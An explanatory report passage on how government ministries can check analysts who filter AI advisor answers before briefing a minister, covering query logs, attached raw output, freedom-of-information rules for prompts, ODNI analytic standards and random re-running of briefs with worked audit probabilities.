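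An agent loyal to its user would not fix this, because in the port case the user is Silva. It would work for her more faithfully than an ordinary model, and might help her write a more persuasive page. The proposal helps the minister only if she has her own agent. If that agent had clearance for the file, it could read Silva's brief and tell the minister what to ask.

A tool's loyalty to its users can also weaken after it becomes popular. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, traced the history of four earlier kinds of tool whose makers promised they would act for their users, including ad blockers. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began letting some ads through by default, and charged larger advertisers for a place on the list of exceptions. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of Chrome's extension system that limited what ad blockers could do without banning them.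 Google said the change would improve security and speed, and developers disagree about how much blocking power it removed.

Spam filters, by contrast, made inboxes much cleaner, but the people whose messages they stopped lost most of their organised ways to challenge the rules. Gamba and colleagues conclude that a service can improve for each user while users as a group lose their say in how it works. They fear the same for AI agents, because a board of technology companies governs the main standard for connecting agents to data and tools, and user organisations have no formal place on that board. They add that these governance decisions are recent enough to change.

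Ministries also use these models, and could press suppliers for features that serve the decision-maker as well as the person who types the queries. But a minister who gets a clear one-page briefing every Friday may see no reason to ask for such features.

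## Ways an institution can check its gatekeepers

A ministry could use any of the five measures below to check what happens between its AI advisor's answer and the minister's desk, without waiting for suppliers. Silva and Brandt could influence their minister at six points: the question, the context, the model, repetition, editing (shortening and rewording the answer) and the statement of the source. Only a query log covers all six points, and only if somebody compares it with the briefs.

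| Measure | Points it reaches | Main cost | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second route to an advisor | Question, context and repetition; also the model, if the route uses a different one | Another account or clearance, and time to use it | Supply the second user with a selective file |
| Raw output attached to every brief | Editing and statement of the source | Reading time | Ask several times and attach the most convenient answer |
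| A complete query log | All six | Security, and somebody to read it | Use a personal account |
| Written standards for briefs | Editing and statement of the source; also the question and model, if the brief must state them | Training and reviewers | Comply in form only |
| Random re-querying by someone independent | Repetition and editing, or question and context, depending on the test | Skilled staff time | Distort only rarely |

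### A second route to an advisor

In the port case, the minister's private secretary could get a clearance and an account on the closed network, then ask the AI advisor the minister's own question. If the answer differed from Silva's page, the minister would learn that the recommendation depended on how somebody had asked. The secretary would also need to get documents without going through the analysts, who would otherwise still choose which ones the advisor was given.

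The best evidence for a second route comes from settings without an AI advisor. When competent people searched Medline to answer the same question, they found mostly different articles. In Jost's data, leaders did better in crises when agencies could check one another's reports.

Two people who query the same model are not fully independent, because the model can give both the same wrong answer. Suppose a model misreads the compensation clause in 10% of contracts. If a second model misread it equally often but independently, both would be wrong on 1% of contracts. Two people who give the same contract to the same model might both get the wrong reading in nearly 10%. With two different models, the rate of shared errors will often be somewhere in between, since models share much of their training text.

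A second route may also go unused, as the prediction maps did among the Dutch police managers.

### Raw output attached to every brief

If Silva had attached the advisor's eleven pages, the minister could have found the possible loss of 100 million. The disclosure models suggest that a standing rule requiring such attachments would work better than leaving the choice to the analyst, because a missing attachment would then look suspicious.

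The rule takes almost no effort to follow, but the attachments take a long time to read. A ministry that produces 50 briefs a month, each with eleven pages attached, would send its minister 550 extra pages. At two minutes a page, she would need more than 18 hours a month to read them. Some officials read only the summary of the estimate on Iraqi weapons, even though the full document was far shorter than 550 pages. The minister is more likely to use an attachment if the brief tells her where to look, for instance by citing, next to the central estimate, the page that gives the range.

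Attaching one answer to the brief would still not have revealed the break clause. An analyst can also ask the advisor for a one-page answer, so that the raw output leaves out as much as the brief does. The brief should therefore also state the exact question and how many times the analyst asked it. An analyst who lied about the number would be making a false statement that a log could expose, whereas leaving out an answer currently breaks no rule.

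### Query logs

The strongest evidence for keeping logs comes from cases where they exposed how officials had used ChatGPT. The spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers about humanities grants showed a judge how the government had chosen which grants to target. In Bellingham, a city in Washington State, an employee asked ChatGPT to write contract requirements that would "favor" one software company, according to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026). The city opened an independent investigation after reporters obtained the messages. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) describes the chat logs of Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia. ChatGPT had written most of a data centre ordinance that the city passed without a public hearing. Spell later asked ChatGPT to reword a text so that it would not sound as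 if "we broke the law".

In all three cases, outsiders read the records after the decision. A log protects the minister only if somebody reads it before she signs, or if analysts expect that somebody will.

Many offices keep no such log. Redbox is a chatbot that the British government built for its own civil servants, and about 2,000 of them used it in early 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Redbox*, the system kept users' inputs for 30 days, and the data was "not accessible, even to administrators". This protected users' privacy, but a permanent secretary who doubted a brief could not have looked up the questions behind it. The Scottish Government (2025) recorded visits to AI websites but not the queries or the answers.

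Personal accounts are a more basic gap. The Scottish Government found no visits to ChatGPT by its ministers, but its *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* explains that it checked only the devices it managed and kept access logs for six months. Those logs would not show a minister or analyst using ChatGPT on a private phone. The port analysts could not safely paste the secret bids into a chatbot on a personal account, but they could describe the contract in general terms, try out different questions at home, and enter only the most promising one on the closed network.

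Users may also control their own logs. Some of the ChatGPT histories released by cities in Washington State end with staff asking the chatbot how to export their history, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). Staff who export their own records could delete a conversation first. According to MRSC, which advises local governments in the state, Seattle reduces this risk by approving only AI tools that can export every prompt and output. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* warns that AI systems generally lack adequate functions for managing records, so an institution may have to copy important conversations into another system.

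### Prompts as public records

Freedom-of-information law can give people outside an institution access to prompts. In the best-known British case, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology received a request from the magazine *New Scientist* on 14 January 2025 for Peter Kyle's entire ChatGPT history. The department's *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) records that it refused on 11 February. The department said the history included personal prompts, so *New Scientist* asked for only the prompts he had made "in an official capacity", and got them.

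City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that Kyle asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. A government spokesperson said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice he got from officials. The release of his queries shows that such records can become public, but not how staff had shaped any advice to him, because he queried the chatbot himself.

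Later requests were less successful. The same department refused to search for all ministers' chatbot conversations, saying the work would exceed the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours (*Records of interactions with ChatGPT*, 2025). In December 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, accepted that the Home Office did not hold the information a requester wanted about its use of ChatGPT (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*).

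The ICO's guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, states that when staff use AI for work, their prompts and the answers are subject to freedom of information law. An authority must search any AI tool that keeps past conversations, and should move official material into its main records. But the law covers only information that an authority holds, so a department whose chatbot deletes everything after a month will have little to release from earlier conversations.

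American federal rules leave more to judgment. In August 2026 the National Archives told agencies that using AI "does not, in and of itself" create a federal record (Government Executive, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, 2026). Prompts and answers may still count as records if they influence an agency's wider work. FedScoop reports that agencies do not have to keep material from AI use for "personal convenience". An analyst might in good faith put four discarded answers in that category, although a suspicious minister would most want to see those answers. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that create no records of their AI use shield their decisions from oversight.

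Washington State's 2023 guidelines say that AI-generated content should identify the model, the exact prompt and the person who reviewed the output. Sanford (2025), in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*, found that few published documents seemed to comply. HeraldNet's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* reports that none of the records in the investigation disclosed the use of AI. Lawyers disagree about what staff must keep. King County treats prompts and answers about county business as public records with retention requirements, while the law firm Schwabe, in *Navigating the Digital Tide*, compares prompts to browser history, which agencies can usually delete.

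The prospect of publication may discourage useful questions. An analyst might want to ask for the strongest evidence that the minister is wrong, or what a term she ought to know means. If she fears seeing the question in a newspaper, she may not ask it, or may ask it on her own phone. After the Kyle release, a column in The New World asked whether such disclosures would stop politicians from using AI.

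There is little evidence on how much people hold back when they know that others may read their queries to an AI. Staff in Washington State were hardly guarded, and one typed "Generate a picture of me looking awesome", but they may never have imagined that anybody would read their queries. A ministry could limit the problem by letting one auditor, rather than the analysts' managers, read the log. It could not promise complete secrecy, because it might still have to release the log to a court or in response to an information request.

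### Standards for sources, uncertainty and dissent

The most developed written standards for briefs come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, requires analysts to explain how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. Analysts must also report significant disagreements, such as those between agencies. Reporting disagreements in writing is an easier substitute for multiple advocacy, in which advisers argue in front of the leader.

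Analysts must also use fixed terms for probabilities. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. Under this rule, Brandt could have reported the one in ten chance of a serious dispute as "very unlikely". He would have found it hard to justify leaving it out, because the directive stresses unlikely events with serious consequences. The fixed terms still lose some information, since a 5% risk and a 20% risk can get the same label.

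ICD 203 might not have kept the break clause in the brief. It requires analysts to consider alternatives, but because US intelligence agencies do not recommend policies, these are alternative explanations and possible futures rather than options for a minister. A ministry that adopted the directive would have to add a rule requiring every brief to list the serious options the advisor proposed.

A companion directive, ODNI's ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires an endnote whenever a judgment depends on a source, and encourages a short statement of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. If an analyst cites something that might disappear, such as a chat transcript, the agency must normally keep a copy for at least a year. But under the directive, analysts should avoid exhaustive lists of sources and may not add optional references merely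 to show how widely they searched. These limits keep products readable, but an analyst who asked an AI advisor five times and cited one answer could comply without mentioning the other four.

In December 2024, ODNI issued a further standard that covers citing generative AI, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT* explains that analysts must describe an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed, and notes that a different prompt or model version can change the result. A brief that met such a standard would help the minister see which model was used and perhaps what it was asked, which most rules about sources don't cover.

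ODNI checks compliance by evaluating hundreds of finished products, confidentially surveying thousands of analysts and managers each year, interviewing senior readers and reporting to Congress, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. Analysts who think somebody has politicised their work can complain confidentially to an ombudsman.

It is much less clear whether the standards improve decisions. Van Gelder's *The ODNI Rating Scale* (2019) questioned whether the scale for scoring products was reliable, valid and efficient. The same year, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people use criteria based on ICD 203 to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable even after training, but averages across several raters were consistent. They recommended at least three raters per report. Even consistent ratings would not prove that highly rated reports are more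 accurate or that leaders decide better after reading them. A ministry could adopt the standards because they make omissions easier to spot, but a gain in accuracy is unproven.

### The AlgorithmWatch guidelines

The guidelines that Helming and Marsh wrote for AlgorithmWatch directly address chatbots in political decisions. Under them, staff should treat every answer as a first draft that reflects choices the user didn't make, and show how they challenged or accepted those choices. The named owner of a piece of work keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the owner accepted or doubted, and whether they considered other ways of framing the issue. A second person checks this record before the work goes further and sends it back if it is inadequate. The team also meets periodically to review a sample of finished work alongside the records.

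In the guidelines' worked example, an official lists the people affected by traffic congestion and their interests before opening the chatbot, then marks anything added afterwards. This is an easy way to find out where an idea came from. If Silva and Brandt had each written down what the minister might want from a port before their first query, a colleague could have seen that one had started from costs and the other from security.

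The guidelines deal with framing better than most rules do. A checker who asked Silva which other options she had considered might well have heard about the break clause. But the owner writes the record, so a gatekeeper who wants to mislead can leave out the awkward answers. A complete log would let the checker test the owner's account. Helming and Marsh are mainly concerned with a chatbot that narrows an honest user's view, rather than a user who narrows the minister's. The guidelines also include no trial showing that teams who follow them give better advice.

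### Re-running briefs at random

A ministry can also have someone outside the analysts' chain of command choose some briefs at random and query the AI advisor again. The auditor can repeat the analyst's exact question with the same documents to test whether the reported answer was typical. If an analyst kept asking until she got an approval that the advisor gives in only one run in five, a single repeat would contradict her brief 80% of the time. It would probably not contradict Silva's brief, because four of her five answers recommended approval. To expose Silva's framing, the auditor would have to start from the minister's original question and choose the documents afresh.

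Suppose analysts distort 3 of the ministry's 50 briefs each month, and the auditor re-runs 5. The chance that all five are sound is:

(47/50) × (46/49) × (45/48) × (44/47) × (43/46) ≈ 0.724

The auditor has about a 28% chance of picking at least one distorted brief in a month. Over six months, the chance rises to about 86% (1 − 0.724^6).

Picking a distorted brief is not the same as recognising it. The chance of discovery falls if some re-runs fail to reveal the distortion.

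| Share of distortions that a re-run reveals | Chance of finding at least one in a month | Over six months |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28% | 86% |
| 80% | 22% | 78% |
| 50% | 14% | 61% |
| 25% | 7% | 37% |

If re-runs reveal half of the distortions, the auditor would have to re-run ten briefs a month instead of five to get back to about 85% over six months. At three hours each, that would take 30 hours a month.

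Re-runs will also contradict some honest briefs, because the advisor's answers vary. If this happens with one honest brief in ten, the auditor, who would re-run 30 briefs in six months, could expect about three false alarms but only one real discovery. The auditor should therefore treat a contradiction as a reason to read the log and talk to the analyst, not as proof of misconduct.

Random checks are much better at catching repeated distortion than a single instance. If an analyst distorts only the brief on the port contract, the auditor has a 10% chance of picking that brief, and a 5% chance of discovering the distortion if re-runs reveal half of all distortions. The ministry should re-run every brief on a decision that large and choose randomly among the rest.

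Most evidence that audits change behaviour comes from other fields. In an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, Benjamin Olken (2007) found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Auditing a brief is harder than measuring a road and pricing its materials, because a brief may mislead even when all its figures are correct.

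### What suits a small unit

A unit of three analysts can adopt the easiest measures immediately. It can attach the AI's raw output to each brief, print the exact question at the top, and state how often the analyst asked and which serious options the brief leaves out. It can also save its query history automatically on the closed network. One analyst can be responsible for each brief while another checks it, as Helming and Marsh recommend, although colleagues who share an office and a manager may hesitate to challenge each other.

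Random audits work poorly for a unit this small. If it writes five briefs a month and distorts them at about the same rate as the larger ministry, about 2 of its 30 briefs in six months will be distorted. Re-running one brief in ten would check three of them, with only a 19% chance of picking at least one distorted brief. The unit also has nobody independent to do the re-runs. It could swap a few briefs each year with a cleared team in another ministry, and send that team every brief on a very large contract.

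A full programme like ODNI's needs a large organisation, with trained reviewers, an ombudsman and enough briefs for patterns to appear. Regular reading of complete logs also needs a large organisation, because the reader must understand the subject, hold the right clearances and not depend on the analysts' manager for promotion. A large ministry can also pay for a second model and for someone other than the analysts to query it. The port minister may need only one cleared person in her private office who can open the log, ask the advisor the minister's own question and show her the answers missing from the brief.
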